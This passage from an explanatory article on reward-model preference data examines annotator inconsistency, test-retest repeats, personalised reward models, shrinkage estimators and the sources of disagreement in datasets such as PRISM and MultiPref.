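Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to those in which one person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 of these, the scores were at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. The researchers sorted these 44 cases by reading the exchanges.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
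| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | The chatbot repeats the prompt back | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The chatbot agrees that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63 and 85 |

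The reasoning behind the first two categories is that nobody could care enough about a routine greeting to score it 10 one time and 100 another, but a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

The researchers sorted the contradictions by what they thought a person could plausibly prefer, not by anything the annotators reported. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and treat the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme. But they used the content to assign the categories, so a strong link was likely whatever the annotators were thinking. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data.

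The 44 cases also can't show how common either kind of answer is, because the researchers selected them for inconsistency and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. Forty-four contradictions would be a low rate alongside 1,000 such repeats but a very high one alongside 60.

Scores also differ from choices. PRISM participants scored competing responses, so the score for a greeting could depend on the responses it was compared with. Some people may use a slider carelessly but still know which of two responses they want. Someone who scores every response 40 points higher on one day would still make the same pairwise choices. Preference reversals are a reason to expect that ratings and choices will sometimes favor different responses.

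Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the reply that random utility models already account for inconsistent answers. They agree that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, the developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it. But they argue that the same model would also fit someone with no preference, and someone who reacts to wording or to the order of the responses. A developer would want to leave out the answers of the person with no preference and improve the question for the person who reacts to wording or order.

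### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average harm ratings by 13.2 points.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. For each person and each harm theme, such as privacy or child safety, the researchers measured how much the person's ratings varied across different prompts on that theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. The ratio is low for someone who rates every privacy prompt about the same, and high for someone who rates one privacy prompt 10 and another 90. The second person might be guessing, or they might think some privacy questions are harmless and others serious, and give the same ratings a month later.

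Annotators with lower ratios also rated prompts as more harmful (correlation −0.65). The half with the lowest ratios gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so removing the higher-ratio half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To find the flipped verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everybody, 17 prompts changed verdict when all five annotators came from the more uniform half, and 11 when all five came from the less uniform half. The researchers don't show how they got 18.6% from these counts. They also don't report how many verdicts would flip if the panels came from a random half of the annotators, though some close calls probably would.

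Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that inconsistent people lean towards permissive ratings, so their errors don't cancel out. But if the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish between prompts, filtering would remove a more permissive viewpoint, and the loss would look like a gain in data quality. Asking the same people to rate the same prompts again would help settle this, but PluriHarms has no such repeats.

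The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call the effect of filtering on such a model an open question. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. If the same is true of carelessness, a developer couldn't use background to screen for it, and models that estimate λ from background would miss most of it.

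One recommendation for new datasets is to repeat 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For example, if five annotators rate 2,000 items each for $5,000 in total, repeating 5% adds $250 and gives 100 repeats per person. The suggested minimum for judging one annotator is 15 to 20 repeats, but with 20, someone who truly agrees with their earlier answers 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. With 100, the range narrows to about 67% to 83%.

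### Noisy answers and stable people

People can also be very consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again with the order reversed. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No score moved by more than one point.

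The repeats came in the same round, sometimes only 12 items later, so memory may have helped annotators repeat their answers. The question was also narrower than which response is better. Even so, annotators were most consistent with themselves about meaning, yet agreed with each other least about it. Agreement between annotators was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That pattern suggests a lasting difference between people, perhaps in how they read the word "meaning".

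Even a single expert's consistency depends on the kind of judgment. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and name the function of each segment, three times per myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months between readings. On the same sort of scale, the reader's agreement with their own earlier readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began and 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The reader had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference, but one person can't show how common it is.

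A person's answers to single questions can be unreliable even when a score that combines many of them is stable. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares 200 people's answers with their own answers two weeks later. They gave the same answer to 80% of questions from a general social survey and 58% of items in a personality questionnaire, and made the same choice in 53% of economic games. But the broad trait scores calculated from the personality items had a correlation of 0.88 between the two sessions, because the errors in single answers had largely cancelled out. A developer with many related choices from one annotator could learn a stable preference in the same way, even if the annotator would change a quarter of those choices when asked again.

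### Checking consistency without repeats

If no question repeats, a developer can look for choices that contradict one another. An annotator who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has made a cycle, which no ranking of the three responses can produce. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes measuring an annotator's consistency by the share of triples that are transitive, meaning they contain no cycle. This measure requires no second session, so memory and changes of mind between sessions don't affect it.

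The share of transitive triples has to be corrected for chance. When annotators must pick a winner, three comparisons can come out in eight ways, six of them transitive, so someone flipping a coin would look consistent 75% of the time. With a tie option, 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are transitive, or 48%. Amidei subtracts the chance rate from the observed share and divides by the largest possible gain over chance. An annotator with eight transitive triples out of ten scores (0.8 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48) = 0.61 if ties were allowed, but (0.8 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.20 if they weren't. Because the chance rate is so high without ties, Amidei considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices, which make up much of the data for reward models.

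Cycles are a weak signal of annotator noise under the Bradley-Terry model. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, an annotator with λ = 1 would produce a cycle 13% of the time, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random. Over ten triples, that is an average of 1.3 cycles against 2.5, which is too close to tell the two people apart. If asked the same questions again, the first would repeat their answers 67% of the time and the second 50%.

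Cycles can also mislead about how careful an annotator was. In Amidei's example, someone who judges two pairs of sentences on grammar and the third on fluency may produce a cycle even though each choice was careful. Someone who always clicks the longer response never produces one, however little they read. As with Si's test, datasets with only two responses per prompt have no triples to check.

Where triples do exist, a count of cycles is informative only when compared with a suitable baseline. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI models' choices between films with those of a coin-flipper and of a simulated chooser who follows a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same choices. The method would work for human annotators too. An annotator with about as many cycles as the coin-flipper may be guessing. An annotator with clearly fewer cycles than the coin-flipper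 but more than the simulated chooser has preferences that don't fit on a single scale, and treating the excess as ordinary noise would be a mistake.

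## Whether fitted types predict the same people's later choices

Linked data also allow a check that needs no repeated questions. A developer fits preference types, or a separate reward function for each person, to some of a person's choices and then predicts that person's other choices. A fit that captured lasting tastes should predict those choices better than one reward model shared by everybody, but a fit that captured chance should not. Dev, who picked the long response once in five comparisons, looked like a type of his own. If that was chance, a model that expects him to prefer short responses will do badly on his next fifty choices.

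The usual score is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen choices in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. The developer should split the data by prompt or conversation, because comparisons from the same prompt often share a response, and a model can otherwise score well by memorizing which response won. Training on earlier choices and testing on the latest ones comes closest to testing whether the model predicts what a person will want next.

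Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward. Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive λ doesn't change their order, so a model in which people differ only in λ can't be more accurate than a shared model, although it can fit the choice probabilities better. If two models are otherwise alike, a gain in accuracy has to come from people who rank some responses differently.

### How much accuracy there is to gain

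*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares guessing a person's choice with and without knowing who is choosing. Let z be a person's chance of choosing A. A guesser who doesn't know the person does best by always picking the majority's choice, and is right with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A guesser who knows the person is right with probability E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. The table applies both formulas to the three populations from the first section that each produce a 70/30 vote.

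| Population | Same choice when asked again | Best accuracy, person unknown | Best accuracy, person known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Split | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Indifferent | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the indifferent population, 40% of people always choose A and the rest flip coins. Knowing who is choosing doesn't improve held-out accuracy, because nobody prefers B and A is therefore a best guess for everyone. Lasting differences between people improve accuracy only if they change the best guess, so a gain of zero doesn't show that everyone is alike.

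The last column is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any model can reach. Test-retest agreement bounds it. Suppose a person chooses their favourite in a pair with probability ½ + q. They repeat their choice with probability ½ + 2q², and the best prediction is right with probability ½ + q. If the agreement rate averaged over many pairs is a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It equals a if people are either certain or guessing on each pair, as in the indifferent population, and reaches the upper bound if q is the same for every person and pair. An agreement rate of 68%, as in the small chatbot study described earlier, would put the ceiling between 68% and 80%.

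The calculation assumes that choices are forced and that people don't remember their first answer. Memory raises agreement and makes the ceiling look higher than it is.

### Shuffled identities and planted types

A personalised model can predict choices better than a shared one for reasons unrelated to individual preferences. It usually has more parameters, and the extra flexibility may help it learn what everybody likes. To check for this, a developer can shuffle the annotators' identities, refit the model and measure the gain again. Shuffling keeps every response and vote but breaks the link between one person's choices, so any gain that remains does not come from individual preferences.

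The best shuffle test swaps annotator identities only among people who judged the same item. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shuffled identities this way 5,000 times to test whether annotators have characteristic ways of explaining their labels. The differences between annotators were small, but clearly larger than in the shuffled data. PRISM has only one person per conversation, so a developer has to shuffle across conversations, which also separates people from the topics they ask about. If someone only asks for poems, a personal model may learn what everyone wants from a poem and appear to have learned that person's taste.

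Shuffling fitted weights between users without refitting tests whether a model depends on knowing who the user is, but not whether that knowledge makes the model better. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) audited recommender systems that learn for each user how much weight to give different kinds of information about an item. On one video dataset, swapping the learned weights between users lowered some systems' scores by about 1.2 percentage points. Yet the audit found no benefit from personal weights, even for the least active users, whom they should help most.

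The second control uses simulated people whose rewards the researchers chose. If a method can't find types that are known to exist, its failure to find any in real data is weak evidence that there are none. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) ran this test before studying real annotators. Their model treats a person's reward function as a group reward plus a personal deviation, both calculated from a pretrained reward model's features.

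The researchers simulated 60 people who liked and disliked different combinations of ten traits, such as confidence and formatting, and had them make 14,400 choices. A single reward function predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each person's own function predicted 91%. The researchers also planted two opposed groups in PRISM by altering the features of its real responses. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

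These planted tastes are easier to find than real ones would be, because the simulated people never made a mistake and the researchers dropped pairs on which a person was nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of the simulated people to their own tastes rather than someone else's, so good prediction doesn't require a correct description of each person.

### Results on real annotators

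In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 5,373 comparisons from each of the five busiest annotators in OpenAI's summary data. Personal reward models, and a model with two groups, predicted held-out choices better than a shared model. With Llama 3 8B, the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.006). Five people are too few to show how common such differences in preference are, but they should be easiest to detect in data like this, with thousands of comparisons per person.

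Other methods try to personalise from much less data. *PAL* (Chen and Rege, 2024) represents each person by an ideal point, gives higher rewards to responses closer to that point, and builds the points from a few shared prototypes. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a few basic reward functions and gives each person a weighted average of them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to explain a person's past choices, keeps the explanations that help predict other choices, and turns them into a written persona as input to the reward model.

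The table compares personalised and shared models. The figures for Ryan and colleagues are for their largest model.

| Study | Annotators | Choices per person | Selected for disagreement? | Shared model | Gain from personalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, summaries | 40 | 100 for training, or 50 for new people | No | 60.0% | 5.6 points |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 1,286 | About 4 | No | 62.5% | 8.5 points (affected by a bug) |
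| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 131 | Median 7 | Yes | 71.5% | 0.7 points |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 723 | Median 22 | Yes | 63.5% | 0.5 points |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 | Median 225 | No | 67.0% | 0.0 points |

The largest gain, LoRe's, is the least reliable. When Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe's published code, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. Accuracy was about 98% with this bug. Without it, accuracy was 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe started from. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their published figures.

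Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem because the test pairs contained the same clue. A shuffled-identity control probably would have revealed it, since the clue was the same for everybody and accuracy would have stayed high after the shuffle.

On summaries, when the training data grew from 100 to 150 choices per person, the shared model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.7% and the gain fell from 5.6 points to 2.8. Part of the initial gain may therefore have arisen because the shared model had too little data. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment on summaries.

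Ryan and colleagues looked for users and prompts that would favour personalisation. They kept users with at least five comparisons and prompts that a language model rated as personalisable, then selected pairs on which five AI judges disagreed strongly. They took that disagreement as a sign of controversial or opinionated content, but AI judges may also disagree because two responses are almost equally good, and a person's own choices on such pairs are noisy too.

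Even on this selected data, personas improved the shared reward model in only three of six combinations of dataset and model size, and the gains were well within the confidence intervals (about ±5 points for Chatbot Arena and ±1.7 for PRISM). Three earlier personalised methods, including PAL, scored lower than the shared model, which had the advantage of training on the full, unfiltered datasets. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports similar accuracies of 67.2% and 63.3% for a shared model on personalised subsets of the same two datasets.

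Community Alignment is better suited to detecting individual tastes, since it covers 15,000 people in five countries and includes responses chosen to differ from one another. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 of its English-speaking users, each with at least 50 comparisons. Their fitted model beat the pretrained reward model by 3 points, but setting every personal deviation to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the part of the model shared by all users, which a comparison with the pretrained model alone would not have shown.

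The result held for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a reward function fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to someone else.

This is good evidence against strong individual tastes that these features could express, but the study could have missed weaker or differently encoded tastes. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed features from a reward model trained to capture common preferences. Park and colleagues found that personal models did better when training could also adjust the upper layers of the language model. One study also had more than twenty times as many choices per person as the other, so the two don't contradict each other.

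### Predicting people the model has never seen

A commercial chatbot would have to adapt to new users from a few choices. Researchers usually test this by setting aside some annotators, training the shared part of the model on the rest, and then fitting only a small personal part to each new person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, splits 1,287 PRISM users evenly into seen and unseen groups, with about six conversations per person.

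Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 new people from Community Alignment. The group reward predicted 66.6% of their choices. Adding a personal deviation lowered accuracy to 65.4% when it was fitted to five pairs and 66.1% when it was fitted to 50. The group reward also beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on these people, about the same margin as on people in its training data, so what it learned generalized beyond the annotators it was fitted to.

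*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why adaptation might fail. It studies a one-layer version of the transformer networks used in language models. The network predicts a new person's next choice by averaging the feature differences between the responses they chose and rejected, then applying a fixed linear rule. Because choice probabilities flatten out as preferences strengthen, this average isn't proportional to the person's reward weights, and no linear rule can correct this for everyone. Some predicted probabilities therefore remain wrong even with unlimited choices. The paper proposes adding response times.

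This limit comes from the network, though the paper attributes it to binary choices. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to one person's choices on varied enough pairs would recover the product of λ and that person's reward weights.

### Tests with invented users

Many reported successes come from simulated users. In the PersonalLLM dataset, each user's preferences are a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. Bose and colleagues reached 93.8% accuracy on the most diverse version, compared with 86.4% for a shared model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on PersonalLLM and on two datasets that construct users from dimensions of response quality. Shirali and colleagues also used simulated annotators in their test, who liked long, short or medium-length responses.

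Experiments with simulated users are useful as planted-type controls, because they show that a method can recover the kind of differences the designers built in, from the amount of data they supplied. They are not evidence that real annotators differ in that way. Data generated from a mixture of reward functions favors a method that assumes such a mixture, and simulated users are often perfectly consistent, which makes the accuracy ceiling 100%.

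### Shrinking individual estimates towards the group

When each person makes only a few choices, a separate model for each person mostly fits noise. *EXACT* (2026) tested separate reward models for samples of ten PRISM users with about 20 pairs each. Average accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shrinkage offers a compromise between separate models and a single shared one. It moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the person has supplied less data. Let B be the variance of true values between people and V the variance that chance adds to one person's estimate. The individual estimate gets the weight

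B / (B + V),

and the group average gets the rest. V falls in proportion to the number of choices.

Suppose people pick the long response 70% of the time on average, and individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so B = 0.01. With n choices, V is about 0.7 × 0.3/n. The table shows the estimate for Dev if he keeps choosing the long response 20% of the time.

| Dev's choices | Long responses chosen | Weight on Dev's own rate | Estimated chance that he picks long |
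|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 15 | 3 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.70 | 35% |

After five choices, the model still predicts that Dev will pick the long response. It changes its prediction only after about fifteen choices that show the same pattern.

A developer can estimate B by subtracting the average V from the variance of people's observed rates and setting any negative result to zero. If people differ no more than they would by chance, the estimate is zero and everyone gets the group average. With shrinkage, the developer then avoids personalising to noise without having to decide in advance whether types exist.

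Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, predicted the scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 PRISM participants gave to responses. The predictions combined a shared reward model with an offset for how generously each person scored in general and a slope for how strongly their scores rose with the reward. Compared with one offset and slope for everybody, separate fits for each person reduced the typical prediction error by 7.0%, and shrunken fits reduced it by 8.6%. When Raj trained on each person's earlier scores and tested on later ones, the reduction was 7.6%, so the differences lasted at least through the study.

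Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and offsets helped even after Raj scrambled the rewards so that they carried no information. Offsets cancel out when a person compares two responses, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both with and without the personal adjustments. These results are evidence of stable differences in how people use a scale, but they don't show that people want different responses.

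With about three ratings per person, the method did worse than the shared fit, but from five ratings onwards it did better. Unshrunk fits needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared fit. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) found a similar threshold with 48 people who judged every pair of 37 colours. Their model gave each person their own favourite point in colour space. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a measure of colour similarity shared by everybody predicted slightly better than a separate measure for each person, but with many more pairs, separate measures predicted better.

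Some methods let only a few people depart from the group. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) starts everyone at a common ranking and uses cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data) to decide who gets a personal one. In its simulation of 500 annotators, those with the most unusual rankings and the most comparisons were the first to depart from the common ranking. Eldagla and colleagues penalized personal deviations, which has a similar effect to shrinkage. Tuning led them to the strongest penalty available, but removing the penalty showed no gain either.

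Shrinkage protects against noise but makes estimates less accurate for people whose preferences really are unusual. In Raj's data, it helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%. It has the largest effect on people with few ratings, and if a minority group is also thinly represented, its members' estimates will move towards the majority's. Raj recommends checking the effect on such raters separately when their views matter to the decision.

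### Demographics and stated preferences

If fitted differences between people reflect their values, they might match other information about those people. So far, demographics have predicted them poorly. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the fitted offsets and slopes. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

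Ryan and colleagues found that an AI judge predicted people's choices on PRISM better from their past choices than from their demographics. Their largest model was right 54.4% of the time with no information about the person, 53.9% with demographics and 57.8% with examples of the person's earlier choices. But demographics improved the smallest model's accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

Before making any choices, PRISM participants also wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model, which allows a more direct test. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each fitted persona strongly matched a participant's statement. Personas from the largest model matched their own participant's statement 56.1% of the time and a randomly chosen participant's 46 to 47% of the time.

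The difference was statistically significant, so the personas contain some information about what people said they wanted. But a stranger's statement matched nearly half the time, which suggests that many personas and statements, such as a request for clear and accurate answers, would suit almost anyone. For the two smaller models, the advantage over a random participant was not significant.

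## When a stable difference is a value and when it is not

A model fitted to a person's past choices can predict their later ones without capturing anything the person cares about. An annotator who always picks the longer response is easy to predict, whether they like detail or have stopped reading and click the bigger block of text.

Repeating a question shows whether a person would choose the same way again, but not whether the choice reflects a value. A value here means something the person cares about in a response and would stand by as a reason for choosing it. A person can choose consistently without the choice reflecting a value, and a choice that does reflect one can change when the question is repeated.

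| | Would choose the same way again | Might choose differently next time |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects a value | Someone who thinks it is wrong to hit animals rejects every response that explains how to do it | Someone who cares about honesty and kindness can't settle between a blunt review of a poem and a gentle one |
| Doesn't reflect a value | Someone always picks the longer response, or the first one on the screen, out of habit | Someone clicks without reading |

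Annotators who click out of habit distort a vote more than those who click at random. Suppose 30% of annotators don't read the two responses they compare, and 60% of those who read carefully prefer the shorter one. If the 30% click at random, the shorter response gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of the votes and still wins. If they always click the longer one, the shorter response gets 42% and loses, however many votes the developer collects. Repeating the question would expose the random clickers, because their answers would vary, but it wouldn't expose the habitual ones.

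Other checks can expose a habit. Swapping the order of the two responses identifies annotators who always choose the first one. To test whether annotators favor length itself, a developer can pad a response with repetition, since a person who wants detail has no reason to prefer the padded version.

### Inconsistent answers on purpose

Economists have the best evidence that inconsistent answers can be deliberate. In the main experiment of *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017), 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries with stated prizes and odds. In one part, they answered each of seven questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them in advance that the questions would repeat. Only one randomly chosen round of the repeated questions counted for payment, so students couldn't spread their bets across several payouts. Even so, 71%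 gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart and unannounced.

Almost all of this variation happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. For example, one lottery paid at least $1.90 and at most $3.85, while the other paid either $0.80 or $4.70 with equal chances. On that question, 48% of students varied their answer across the three consecutive repeats.

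Agranov and Ortoleva then asked the students why. Two assistants who didn't know the study's purpose sorted the written replies. They agreed on the category for 52 of the students who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 said they had done it on purpose, six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none called it a mistake. Most of the 41 mentioned hedging or the different risks of the two lotteries.

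A smaller experiment with 57 students comes closer to a conflict between values. The students could give $13 to each of three people, including themselves, or take $17, give $27 to a second person and leave the third with $1. When asked three times in a row, 42% chose each option at least once.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise when the option to do so is obvious, but dispute that this explains ordinary inconsistency. They note that in the original experiment the average payouts of the two lotteries differed by at least 15 tokens (worth five cents each) on every easy question and by at most 7.25 on every hard one. Students may therefore have chosen inconsistently on the hard questions because the lotteries were close in value, as quantal response predicts.

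Researchers tested whether people choose inconsistently because they want to mix the options. They had 103 students in Zurich judge 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, with the repeats spread out. The students later chose their preferred odds of receiving each lottery, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25. If they had been inconsistent in order to mix the lotteries, their earlier choices should have matched these odds, but the researchers rejected that hypothesis. In another of their experiments, people paid for a coin flip to decide for them only 4.5% of the time it was available.

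Announcing the repeats may also have suggested to students that they were supposed to vary their answers. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, in *Stable Randomization*, tested this online with instructions that strongly hinted the researchers didn't want people to vary their answers. The share who did so didn't change. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the original finding of persistent inconsistency and found that it depended on conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

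Annotators usually see repeated questions far apart and without warning, which is when closeness in reward best explains inconsistent answers. But a reward gap near zero can mean either that the responses don't differ in any way the person cares about or that two differences they care about cancel out.

A third response can separate these cases. Suppose the blunt review of the poem scores 3 for honesty and 0 for kindness, the gentle review scores the reverse, and a third review scores 2 for both. Someone with λ = 1 who values the two qualities equally would split evenly between the first two reviews but pick the third over either one 73% of the time. Someone who cared about neither quality would choose at random in every pair.

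### From "it persists" to "the model should respect it"

The case for personalising a model to lasting disagreement can be written as four steps.

1. People's choices differ, and the difference persists when they judge again.
2. The difference comes from the people, not from the way the developer asked.
3. A lasting tendency to choose one response over another is a preference for it.
4. The model should respect people's preferences.

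A developer can measure persistence, but, as described earlier, memory and differences in care can inflate the result.

The format of the question can also affect where annotators disagree. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two students judging each item. The students rated each response individually from 1 to 5 and also compared the responses in pairs. Agreement was similar in both formats, but the sets of items with strong disagreement had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

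Students' judgments in the two formats implied the same preference only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. Different students agreed almost as often within each format (54% and 59%). The experiment has no repeats in the same format, so some of the changes would probably have happened even if the format had stayed the same. With only two judges per item, chance also affects which items look disputed. Still, a developer who saw only one format could easily blame the items or the people for disagreement that a different question would have removed.

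Step 3 fails for habits and for mistakes people would correct if they understood them. The main experiment in *Stable Randomization* shows this with 84 students who each made the same choice twenty times on one screen, knowing that at most one of the twenty would count. Some questions had a plainly worse option. For example, a student could choose a bet that paid $25 three times in four and $5 otherwise, or one with those chances reversed. Always taking the better bet is worth $20 on average, and taking the worse one five times in twenty lowers that to $17.50.

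The tendency to mix was stable across four kinds of questions, including games against other students: 52% of students mixed in all four, and 17% never did. Agranov and colleagues then had other students make the twenty choices one at a time, telling them after each choice whether it was the one that counted. Mixing in a plainly worse bet fell by more than 20 percentage points, to about 40% of students, and stayed there when these students returned to the original format. Mixing between a risky bet and a sure payment didn't fall. Part of the stable tendency was therefore a mistake that students dropped once they considered each choice separately, but another part persisted.

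According to Ghafouri and colleagues, before survey researchers treat an answer as a real preference, they check that it persists, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits with the person's related opinions. A habit of choosing long responses would pass most of these checks, because it persists, doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt and predicts later choices.

Step 4 is a moral claim, and measuring annotators cannot establish it. A person may firmly want a chatbot to help with something that would hurt others. Annotators also usually judge on behalf of users, whose wishes may differ from theirs. Respecting a preference can mean giving each person what they asked for or adopting one policy that everybody can accept.

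### When annotators answer different questions

An annotator can also be stable, sincere and attentive but still answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Psychologists who design tests call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the measure does not capture the same thing in everyone who answers it.

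Suppose half of a group reads "helpful" as informative and half reads it as supportive. They compare two replies to someone who has lost their job, one detailed and the other warmer but vaguer. Each annotator picks the same reply every time, and annotators from different halves always disagree. The formula for repeated judgments gives a persistent disagreement τ of 1, the highest possible value, and a preference-type model would find two types. Yet everyone might choose the detailed reply if the developer asked which was more informative, and the warmer reply if asked which was kinder.

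If the two halves of the annotators want different things from a chatbot, personalising it may make sense. If they only interpret a word in the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question. Repeating the question can't distinguish the two cases, because in both, each half gives the same answer every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues name several methods that can help, including differential item functioning analysis, which developers of school tests use to find unfair questions. It compares people from different groups who score about the same on the rest of the test. If the groups do very differently on one question, that question may be measuring something else in one of them. A developer could do the same with annotators who agree on most comparisons. If they split along group lines only when the prompt describes a personal crisis, those comparisons need a closer look.

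Factor analysis identifies which answers rise and fall together. A developer could have annotators rate each response for information, warmth and helpfulness. If helpfulness ratings rise and fall with information ratings in one group and with warmth ratings in another, the two groups probably mean different things by "helpfulness".

Both methods usually compare groups the analyst defined in advance, so they can miss differences that cut across those groups. They also need some questions that everyone reads the same way. Even then, the statistics can't show whether a group reads a word such as "helpful" differently or has different priorities, since someone who cares most about warmth may sincerely think that warmth is what makes a reply helpful. Cognitive interviews give more direct evidence, because researchers ask people to explain in their own words what a question meant and how they reached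 their answer.

Researchers can also show annotators one another's answers. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of labels for toxic comments, had annotators classify their own disagreements. Their answers had matched on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted the other labels as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Toxicity labels aren't preferences, and seeing a colleague's answer may encourage annotators to defer to it. But some of the apparent disagreement came from annotators noticing different true things about a comment.

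### What divided annotators in two public datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why people disagree about chatbot responses. They used the individual judgments behind two datasets that had mostly been available as combined labels. MultiPref, described in the first section, has four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators who scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

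The researchers read 100 pairs that divided annotators from each dataset and listed ten sources of disagreement. Three of them then independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately well, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several sources.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
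|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
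| Refusals | Both refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

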